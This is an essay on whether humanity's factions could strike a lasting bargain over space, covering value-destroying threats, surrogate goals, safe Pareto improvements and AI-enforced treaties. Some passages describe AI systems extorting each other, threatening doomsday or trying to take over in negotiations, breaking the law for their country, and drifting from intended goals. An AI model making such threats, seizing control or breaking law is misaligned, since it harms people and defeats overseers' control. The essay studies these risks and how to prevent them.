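Whether to refuse a bargain depends partly on what would follow the refusal. Suppose a group of free countries would use their galaxies well, so having all of space would be worth 1 to them, and a dictator's galaxies would be worthless. If the dictator takes 17 percent, the deal is worth 0.83. A war that destroyed a fifth of the resources would be worth only 0.8 even if the free countries were certain to win.

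If the dictator's galaxies would instead be as bad as the others are good, the deal is worth 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. A war that the free countries had a 90 percent chance of winning would be worth 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64, so they would need about a 91 percent chance to prefer fighting. If the dictator's galaxies were ten times as bad as that, about an 81 percent chance would be enough. So refusing and fighting makes sense only for a side quite sure it will win, even before counting the people a war would kill. Both sides could also refuse any permanent division and stay home for now, which avoids the war if they can trust each other to stay.

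Better terms could make the deal less objectionable. The *Plan A* scenario bans slavery and torture, and a defender in the comments suggested adding a right to leave. If such rules made the dictator's galaxies worthless instead of terrible, they would raise the value of the deal from 0.66 to 0.83. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an AI on every spacecraft to enforce a similar minimal code. The commenter thought that these rules were poorly defined and far from sufficient, and that losing the value those regions could have had would still be very significant. The defender agreed that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define.

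The defender argued mainly from history. People once fought constant wars over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be terrible, and agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other deals they have tried. The defender also doubted that settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

Another commenter replied that AI could prevent such changes. Once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, the commenter argued, somebody will, and others will follow to prove their loyalty. The defender expected this to affect only a small part of space, and suggested forbidding permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. The worry seems stronger than the reply. Religions have changed partly because nobody could stop their followers from changing their minds, and a dictator with the same technology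 could use it on everyone.

The second commenter would prefer to extrapolate what people would want on reflection, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. The defender was sympathetic but didn't have a one-paragraph explanation of it that a fairly smart reader would accept as fair, which is a drawback for something that billions of people would have to agree to.

Negotiators could also change who receives the share, or allocate only a small part of space at first. A share based on China's population could go to its 1.4 billion people instead of its government, although the government would have to sign the agreement. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and each further shell of space later, through some future competition or civic process. The essay proposes this to prevent permanent inequality of wealth, but it would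 also limit what any present ruler could secure, because everything within 1,000 light years is a small part of one galaxy.

### Seeking power instead of compromise

Someone who expects values to stay far apart might decide to seek power rather than share it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* concludes that if the future almost certainly won't converge on the correct moral views, you should try to ensure that your own views determine it. It also argues that trade is unlikely to matter much, because trade helps only if some people, but not everyone, hold the right view and have significant power.

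Forethought itself gives an argument for putting one person in charge. Suppose the future will be nearly worthless if humanity gets any of five big decisions wrong. If five separate groups each make one decision, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. A single ruler who has a 30 percent chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, is less likely to get any particular decision right but raises the chance of a good future from about 8 percent to 30 percent. Such a ruler would be hard to identify, because most people who want the job presumably think they qualify.

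Moorhouse and MacAskill answer the power-seeker mainly with their earlier comparison between a world where hardly anybody's values converge and one where they broadly do. In the first world, if you have a billionth of all power and increase it a hundredfold, the future's value rises from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 of what it would be if you had all the power, a gain of about one millionth. The starting value is ten times your share of power because you might influence some major decisions and gain from moral trade.

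In the second world, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving future achieves 10 percent of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 therefore also adds one millionth of that potential in expected value. Improving a surviving future by slightly more than one millionth of its potential would add the same amount. Forethought thinks a lifetime of ordinary work can exceed both figures, so it makes sense to act mainly as if you live in the second world.

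The comparison leaves out how likely each world is. If the two worlds are equally likely, ordinary work has to raise the chance of survival by about one in 100,000 to match power-seeking. If the world without convergence is 99 times as likely, ordinary work has to raise that chance by about one in 1,000, which very few people could hope to do. Anyone persuaded by the earlier arguments for lasting disagreement may find this reply weak. The reply also assumes that you would care equally about an ideal future in both worlds. MacAskill says he would care less about the cosmic scale if values didn't converge, which favours his conclusion, but others may not.

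Raising the chance of survival by even one in 100,000 is a lot to expect from the average career, since 20,000 people who each did so would eliminate a 20 percent risk. Increasing your power a hundredfold is also very hard, and most people who try will fail, because everyone's shares of power have to add up to 100 percent.

The reply is stronger if power has diminishing returns. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post about *Convergence and Compromise* pointed out that trade can have this effect, so that 10 percent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1 percent. If the value of the future grew with the square root of your power, a hundredfold increase in power would raise that value only tenfold. The gain in the first world would then be 0.00000009, less than a tenth of the original figure.

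Diminishing returns are also a reason to spread power widely. Suppose 1 percent of people have the right values. A ruler chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of making the future ideal, so the expected value is 1 percent of the ideal. If everyone has equal power and the 1 percent can get a tenth of what they want through trade, the expected value is 10 percent. Without gains from trade, the two arrangements have the same expected value. But rulers aren't chosen at random, and the commenter expects people who seek power to have worse values than most.

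Forethought concedes in a footnote that its calculation works only for people who aren't already extremely powerful. If value is at least proportional to power, a leader who goes from 1 percent of the world's power to 10 percent gains 9 percentage points of possible value in the world without convergence. In the world with convergence, eliminating every risk to survival would add only 2 points. The calculation may persuade an ordinary reader not to seek power, but it gives the heads of state and of AI companies who would have to negotiate a grand bargain little reason to compromise.

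Forethought's other reasons apply to leaders too. People who pursue what others also want tend to meet less resistance. If you didn't know which person you would turn out to be, you would rather increase the total than give any one person a bigger share. And people who gain power may use it less nobly than they expect. MacAskill doesn't think these reasons are decisive, and notes that movements against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building influence. Doubt about one's own future conduct seems the most important reason for a leader, because someone with unchecked power may never have to admit a mistake.

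*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI researchers who believe that superintelligence, if built properly, should lead to the same result whoever builds it, and that nobody should become dictator for life. This would remove the reason to seek power, but only if reflection leads different builders to the same conclusions. Otherwise, each will have a reason to build superintelligence first.

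According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, *Plan A* also raises the concern that people who expect space to be divided by bargaining power will spend the transition to superintelligence competing for power instead of reducing its risks. Suppose ten equally powerful leaders each expect a tenth of space, and humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, so each can expect 8 percent of space on average. If one leader races ahead, doubling their share but lowering the chance of survival to 70 percent, that leader can expect 14 percent. But if all ten race, their shares stay the same, and if the chance of survival falls to 40 percent, each can expect only 4 percent. All ten would be better off with an agreement not to race, provided each could trust the other nine to keep it.

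## Whether threats would destroy the gains

If leaders could commit to not racing, they could also commit to carrying out threats. People with different values can trade because each can make a believable promise about something the other cares about. But anyone who can promise to stop doing something you hate in return for payment can also promise to start doing it unless you pay. A *value-destroying threat* is a commitment to make the world worse by another party's values unless that party concedes something. Forethought thinks such threats could destroy most of the value of a future built on compromise, or even make it worse than extinction.

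### Telling a threat from a trade

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice already farms animals for food and Bob pays her to stop, both gain. But suppose Alice has no use for animals, and commits to mistreating vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether he gives up the resources or refuses and the animals suffer, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

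One test for a threat is to ask what each party would have wanted if the other had never existed. Without Bob, an Alice who farms animals for food would still farm them, but an Alice who threatens to hurt them would leave them alone, because her only reason to hurt them is that Bob minds.

The payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from ordinary trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a website about risks of extreme suffering, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Any payment below $10,000 leaves both of them better off than if she presses it, so they could haggle over the amount as they would over the price of a house. This is extortion because Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had simply pursued her own interests. That default isn't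 always clear. By this definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is also extortion, since a purely selfish person wouldn't help, but most people benefit from having the law.

Technology could further blur the line between threats and trades. MacAskill notes that some groups might modify themselves to produce things that others regard as bad. If Alice gave herself a real taste for cruelty, she would hurt animals even if Bob did not exist, so paying her to stop would look like an ordinary trade. You would have to know why she acquired the taste to tell that she was making a threat.

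### What a few executed threats could cost

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people.

Executed threats could be much worse. Suppose 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying them out and the other 99 percent goes to the best possible uses. If harms and goods count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, two points below the maximum. But on a view where those harms count a hundred times as heavily as equal goods, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone might hold such a view because they give priority to suffering, or because some harms turn out to take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them.

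Even with equal weights, the loss could be large for a group that has little. In the earlier estimate, altruists with linear preferences gained 1 percent of the galaxies through trade, which brought the future to about 1.1 percent of its potential. If others carried out threats by using another 1 percent to make things as bad, by the altruists' standards, as the best things are good, the future would be worth only about 0.1 percent of its potential.

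Forethought works out what compromise would achieve on different kinds of moral view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources:

| Kind of view | Mostly great future without threats? | With some executed threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, counted jointly, bads weighted heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
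| Bounded above, counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, and probably zero or negative |
| Unbounded above, bads not weighted heavily | Unlikely, unless other common views are compatible with it | Much the same |
| Unbounded above, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely, for the same reason | Unlikely |

On one view that counts goods and bads jointly, further improvement stops mattering once the good exceeds the bad by 10 units. A future with 99 units of good and 1 of bad has a balance of 98, far above that threshold. If harms are weighted a hundredfold, the balance drops to −1, well below it. Forethought's verdict here depends on the exact weight, though. If harms counted 80 times as much as goods, the balance would be 19, and the future would still be about as good as it could get on this view.

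Executed threats lower the score more when goods and bads are counted separately. With the limits used earlier, 1 for the good and −1 for the bad, a large civilisation with some executed threats will probably reach both limits and score 0. If the lower limit is −5 instead, it will probably score −4. With no lower limit, each additional executed threat lowers the score further.

On unbounded views, compromise is unlikely to produce a mostly great future even without threats. So among the views on which compromise works well, only the first in the table is fairly safe from threats. Since Forethought is very unsure which view is correct, it concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

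### Refusing to give in

If everyone knows you will never pay, nobody has much reason to threaten you. The United States, for example, has a public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands. Paying a ransom also encourages others to make threats.

Retaliation can strengthen a refusal. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, she has to risk $2,500 instead of $500 to gain the same $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that fear of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. But if Alice presses her button anyway, retaliation destroys even more money. And a party that builds weapons for retaliation may look just like one that plans to make threats.

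Refusing is also a poor response to someone who has already committed to carrying out the threat. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends giving in some of the time, a rule he takes from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. In one example, someone proposes how to divide $10 with you, and neither of you gets anything if you say no. You think an equal split is fair, but they offer you $4 and keep $6. You accept with a probability just under 5/6, so they average just under $5 and would have done better to offer half. If they offer you only $1, you accept with a probability just under 5/9. When threatened, you likewise give in often enough to avoid most of the damage, but not so often that threatening you is worthwhile. Samin thinks smart agents that understand this probably won't threaten one another.

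A commenter replied that the target wants to resist whatever the threatener does, so that the threatener adapts and leaves them alone, but the threatener likewise wants to threaten whatever the target does, so that the target adapts and gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution to this problem, even when both agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The commenter accepted that targets might have some advantages, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but thought threateners might have others.

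The rule also works badly if people disagree about what is fair, and parties to a grand bargain would probably disagree a great deal. If the person who offered you $4 honestly thought a 60–40 split was fair, the deal would still fail one time in six. With $10 at stake, you would both end up with nothing, but if a deal to avert a threat failed, somebody would carry out the threat.

### Giving threats a harmless target

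Another approach accepts that some threats will fail and be carried out, and tries to make the result harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) describes how it might work. In Baumann's example, a woman fears that someone will threaten to kill her for money. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her, so if she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she survives.

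This added aim is a *surrogate goal*. It does nothing to stop extortion, because she should give in to threats about the sphere as often as she would have given in to death threats. People can't easily edit their values like this, but developers might build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

The extortionist has to prefer the new target, which is hard to arrange. If threatening the sphere works less well for him than threatening her life did, he may keep threatening her life or punish her for the change. If it works better, she will lose more money. She can't find the balance without knowing what he stands to lose from each threat, and he may keep that private. Baumann says in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that she could make the sphere a somewhat easier target to be safe, but this weakens her bargaining position.

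He also has to believe that she cares about the sphere. We mostly learn what people value by watching what they do, and she isn't supposed to waste effort preventing spheres when nobody is threatening to make one. Baumann hopes AI systems could avoid this problem by making their goals transparent.

Having many parties complicates things further. Suppose the woman's relatives also want her to live, and each picks a different surrogate goal. A death threat still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, so the extortionist may go back to the death threat. Extortionists may likewise go back to threatening to cause suffering, because many parties to a grand bargain would want to prevent it.

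Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can adopt surrogate goals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for instance by promising to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a second version of each scenario, the person instead threatens to burn an equal amount of money. They aimed to make the model respond the same way to both versions.

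Just explaining the idea to the model worked much less well than two other methods. One was to train the model further on suitable examples. The other had three steps: the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. These two methods worked about equally well, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The experiment tested only how the target responds, not whether a real extortionist would switch to threatening to burn money. The team also did its further training on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

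### Bargaining as if the costs were real

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off no matter how they would have bargained without it. The parties can accept the change without agreeing on a fair division or predicting who would have won.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim the desert. If both send armies, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

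The two parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can agree to leave the armies at home and let each commission decide only whether to send the country's leader to claim the desert. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever there would have been a war, the two leaders meet in the desert instead, and each country actually gets 1. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of the game, there would have been a war one time in 16, so the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

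The agreement assumes that the parliaments won't choose different commissions once they know that clashes are harmless. Suppose Aliceland appoints one that always claims the desert, while Bobbesia's still claims it a quarter of the time. Aliceland then averages 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25, so Bobbesia would have been better off keeping the risk of war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, predicts that parties will join such agreements only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. How they could check this is an open question.

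Later work has looked for versions that depend on weaker assumptions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the fact. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues let AI systems bargain as they normally would but add a step called renegotiation. If the bargaining ends in conflict, each side proposes a less harmful outcome, and if the proposals match, they adopt that outcome.

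The research agenda gives an example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the say and the other demands 80 percent. By default, the second would set off a doomsday device, but after renegotiation both only try to take over. This is much better than doomsday, but it is still far from a peaceful division of cosmic resources.

Parties could also accidentally lose the chance to use these methods. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that very capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but that this is too uncertain for people to ignore the problem.

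### Banning threats

A grand bargain could outlaw value-destroying threats. Existing laws cover many threats of violence, as well as blackmail and contracts that people sign under duress. But Forethought points out that they don't rule out all value-destroying threats, which suggests that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively. It also isn't clear that all parties would accept such a law, or that it would last.

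The parties might do better to ban the harm itself. If nobody may mistreat animals, Alice loses her leverage over Bob, whether she wants his galaxies or has come to enjoy cruelty. This works for harms that nearly everyone would agree to forbid. It wouldn't protect a believer who regards a rival religion's temples as an abomination, because the rival believers would never agree to ban them. Enforcing a ban would also require monitoring what people do in distant galaxies.

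Threats usually destroy more than they gain. A ban on them, like other limits on brute force, should therefore be easiest to agree on before the parties know which of them will make threats. Even then, each party may prefer to leave enforcement to the others.

### How likely executed threats are

Experts disagree about how often very capable agents would carry out threats. They have published little on the question, partly because they are reluctant to share their work widely when learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the subject deeply, despite its importance.

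Samin and other optimists expect intelligent agents to find ways of bargaining that make threats pointless. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. The research agenda describes one way that smart agents could still fail to avoid conflict. Two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but might have feared that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

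I find DiGiovanni's position the most reasonable of these, since intelligence helps the threatener as well as the target. But even if he is right that conflict is unlikely, the remaining risk may still be too high. On a view that counts harms a hundred times as heavily as goods, executed threats must use less than about half a percent of all resources for the future to be mostly great, even if everything else goes perfectly.

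## Whether an agreement could be enforced across space and time

A ban on threats, like every other term of a grand bargain, needs a means of enforcement. No government can enforce treaties between the great powers, so these treaties already depend on each side finding it worthwhile to comply. Settlers millions of light years apart would have the same problem, and they would also learn of each other's violations millions of years late.

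### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when both would do better to agree on a division beforehand and avoid the losses of war. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*. A party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep a deal it will later be able to reopen.

Suppose an established power and a rising one have ten years of resources to divide, one unit a year. Each would lose one unit in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. The established power has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 20 percent chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units, and the rising power can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. A lasting 65–35 split would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war.

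But next year the established power could expect only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 units from a war, so the rising power would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the established power got everything in the first year, it would end up with only 1.8 units. So it attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side has misjudged the other and it has no need to fear an attack.

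Fearon thinks German leaders reasoned a little like this in 1914, as Russia's army grew. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise. He doubts that such fears often cause a war by themselves. The same fears can also make small concessions dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. In a bargain over space, the equivalent might be an asteroid belt that lets its owner build probes faster than anyone else.

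A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. Each side then needs at least 0.6 to leave the other alone, and the prize is too small to give both that much. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

Advanced AI could make both problems worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage. No sanction could then hold that country to its earlier promises, so its rivals might attack before it gained that advantage. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems too. For example, two religions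 could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would have to honour the result.

### Contracts that AI would enforce

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could solve the commitment problem. Parties with different values would jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold their compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could use AI to enforce a constitution across space and time. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then either put the AI in charge or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AI in many places. As the AIs in use learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Two countries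 could enforce a treaty in much the same way, but each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

Such an arrangement might last a very long time. Computers can correct copying errors almost perfectly, and groups of AI systems can outvote a member whose values have drifted. If each of five systems independently had a 1 percent chance of drifting, a majority would drift about once in 100,000 cases. Voting wouldn't help if all five had the same flaw. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years. They are less sure that people will learn to give AI the intended goals and keep those goals from changing.

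Getting such a treaty started may be harder than making it last. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not what its computers are running, and a country might secretly build the means to break away. A system that promised to punish its own country for cheating might be a fake. The parties would also have to trust these methods before anyone had tested them much, and leaders might find them too strange. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum essay, adds that countries will find it harder to make credible promises about their conduct after AGI if their AI systems would break the law for them.

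A less exotic method is for rivals to expand at the same pace and respond to small violations before they become large ones. This works only if no single violation is decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in a 1972 treaty partly to prevent a decisive first strike, since each was safer from one if both remained vulnerable to retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

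Rivals could also build one superintelligence together. In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), one reader proposed that the United States and China each have some influence over a joint AI that would manage all of space, instead of dividing space between them. The two countries might agree on a process of moral reflection because each expected it to prove its own side right. There would be no second power to break the deal, but a mistake in the AI's design would do much more harm. Another commenter would prefer the two countries to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

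Private deals over future claims to cosmic resources would be hard to enforce. If a government promised every citizen a tradable claim on some stars, people might want to buy and sell shares of those claims before they exist. Common-law courts generally won't enforce a sale of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and people can't put stars they don't own into escrow. An AI could judge who had won such a bet, but someone would still need power over the loser to collect the winnings.

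### If defenders have the advantage

Once people have spread out across space, distance might help enforce an agreement by making some targets hard to hit. Wiblin's *War in space* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each fully settled and with nothing useful left to invent. Lasers across a whole galaxy might deliver 10^35 watts to one target without warning, enough to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker in Andromeda sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

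Missiles can steer, but they travel more slowly than light. At 90 percent of light speed, a missile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders could use lasers to push it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching it. Invading ships would have to slow down, and their exhaust would make them visible for thousands of years. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an analysis pointing out that they would also have to carry their own braking fuel. Accelerating that fuel would take still more fuel.

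The case for defence depends on how fast attackers can travel. At 99.9999 percent of light speed, the same missile would give only two and a half years' warning. The analysis also assumes known physics and a defender that has scattered its people among billions of moving habitats. A new colony around a single star would be much easier to destroy, just as Earth is today. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that technology currently favours attackers in the space around Earth. So distance would give the parties little protection in the early years, when one of them might still be able to seize everything.

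If defence does later have the advantage over attack, the first division of space could be permanent. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

Outsiders also couldn't easily make a galaxy's owners treat its inhabitants decently. A cruel civilisation might create far more suffering than factory farming does now, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it. Even if each of 20 billion galaxies had only a one in a billion chance of ending up with such a civilisation, we should expect about 20 of them to have one.

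Defence dominance also wouldn't stop people from racing for unclaimed galaxies. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 99.9 percent of light speed would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 9 million years before one travelling at 99 percent, but it would need about three and a half times as much energy. Each further nine added to the speed would roughly triple the energy again and save a tenth as much time as the one before, yet arriving a day before a rival might be enough to claim the galaxy.

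It's unclear how much a race to claim resources in space would waste. Launching small probes would take so little of the Sun's energy that tripling it a few times would hardly matter. The waste would be serious if racers used up whole stars to launch more and faster probes. Such a race might also favour groups that want only to acquire and consume resources.

### Earl and Andy

Forethought gives an example of why it is difficult to trade at a distance. Earl lives on Earth, and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From far away, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy has kept his word. Even if Earl can tell that Andy has cheated, the news takes over two million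 years to reach him. Earl runs hedonium all that time, and Andy's other trading partners may not hear about the fraud until much later.

The delay may matter less than the difficulty of detecting cheating. Suppose Andy gives up 1 and receives 2 in each year of honest trade, and the trade could continue for a billion years. If Earl is certain to notice cheating, Andy keeps about 2 million by cheating but loses nearly a billion in future gains. Cheating leaves him better off only if the chance that Earl ever finds out is below about 50%. Andy might still cheat if he were impatient or expected the trade to end soon.

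Governing at such distances would be harder still. According to Forethought, past empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time ships took to carry messages between England and Australia. A message to Andromeda would take about ten million times as long. A government on Earth could hardly collect a tax from every galaxy to pay for moral public goods.

Some crimes would leave nobody to punish them. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might cause *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger this deliberately. If it could, one reckless group might destroy every galaxy the bubble could reach.

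### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought proposed enforcing a minimal code everywhere in advance, building on an idea in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space. It named the proposal after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does little else.

People would first agree on the code and on the design of an AI to enforce it, even if this meant delaying space settlement. Every probe leaving the solar system would then carry a copy of the AI. When the probe arrived, the AI would keep a decisive advantage over the colony, which might mean monitoring large factories and any new superintelligence. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy. Slow probes that couldn't replicate might safely travel without one, but the AI would have to be in place before anyone launched a probe that could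 win a race for space or destroy a galaxy, because a copy sent later might never catch up.

The AI would stop settlers from seizing other people's territory, racing wastefully, building anything that could destroy the universe, or creating astronomical suffering, including as a means of extortion. It would leave settlers free to choose their own laws, government and way of life. If Earl and Andy wanted a binding contract, they could ask the AI in Andromeda to inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his side of the deal. The AI might also collect taxes for public goods, though Forethought is less committed to this.

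The code could change if, for example, everyone voted to add a prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe and warned every nightwatchman. But an update from Earth would take billions of years to reach some galaxies, and the expansion of space would eventually prevent new messages from arriving. Unless the parties agreed on most of the code before launch, distant settlers might live under very old rules.

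The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Forethought thinks most lives might come after this point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But switching off would be dangerous because it would leave those later lives unprotected, and nothing would stop the people who controlled a galaxy from torturing its inhabitants.

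Enforcement would have to be extremely reliable. If each of 10^21 stars had its own nightwatchman, the chance of any one failing would have to be below one in 10^21 to expect fewer than one failure. If they all shared a design, one bug could affect every colony. Suppose a design has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every nightwatchman has the flaw. With a hundred independent designs used equally, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only a hundredth of the colonies. Many designs would therefore be better for limiting local cruelty, but a single design would be better for preventing vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy everything.

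Writing the code would also be hard. A code that forbade too much could permanently block moral progress, while people would find ways around one that forbade too little. According to the supplement to *AI 2040*, as quoted in a comment on the scenario, even a superintelligence might need to think hard about exactly what counts as torture or slavery. Some people would object to living under a guard they could never remove, however little it interfered.

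Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this much power, because surveillance designed to catch terrorists can also find dissidents. It hopes that people will eventually be able to prove that an AI can enforce only the code it was given. Without strong guarantees of this, Forethought would probably oppose the proposal.

Even a perfect "nightwatchman", an AI placed on space probes to enforce the agreement, wouldn't solve the commitment problem on Earth. The leading country would have to install an AI on its own probes that stopped the country from taking more than its share, at the time when it could most easily refuse.

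### Earlier agreements about unclaimed territory

States have before now made agreements about places that nobody controlled, although none of those places was nearly as valuable as a galaxy. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty froze the existing claims without ruling on them, prohibited new ones, banned military bases and let the parties inspect one another's stations. Britain and Argentina, whose claims overlap, kept to the treaty even though they fought a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie farther north.

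The treaty also allowed a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. Forethought suggests this may have made the agreement possible. Most countries have never joined, and in the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against what it saw as a club of rich states. Mining was the hardest question. The parties negotiated rules for it in 1988, but Australia and France turned against them, and a 1991 protocol banned mining instead. Countries can seek a review of that protocol from 2048. More recently, China and Russia have blocked proposals for new marine reserves in the surrounding ocean, where there are fish to catch.

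The deep seabed has been harder to govern because companies expected to make money there. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared minerals beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international authority to license mining and share the benefits. The United States objected to the terms, which included limits on production and compulsory transfers of technology. A 1994 agreement removed or weakened most of the terms it opposed, and many other industrial countries then joined, but the United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The authority was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining, and dozens of countries wanted a pause or a ban.

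The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has more than a hundred parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It forbids states from claiming any part of outer space and bans nuclear weapons in orbit. On a plain reading, a grand bargain that gave a country its own galaxy would violate it. But the treaty doesn't clearly settle whether a company may own what it extracts. The United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its companies to do so, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared lunar resources a common heritage, but no major space power ratified it. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on such weapons.

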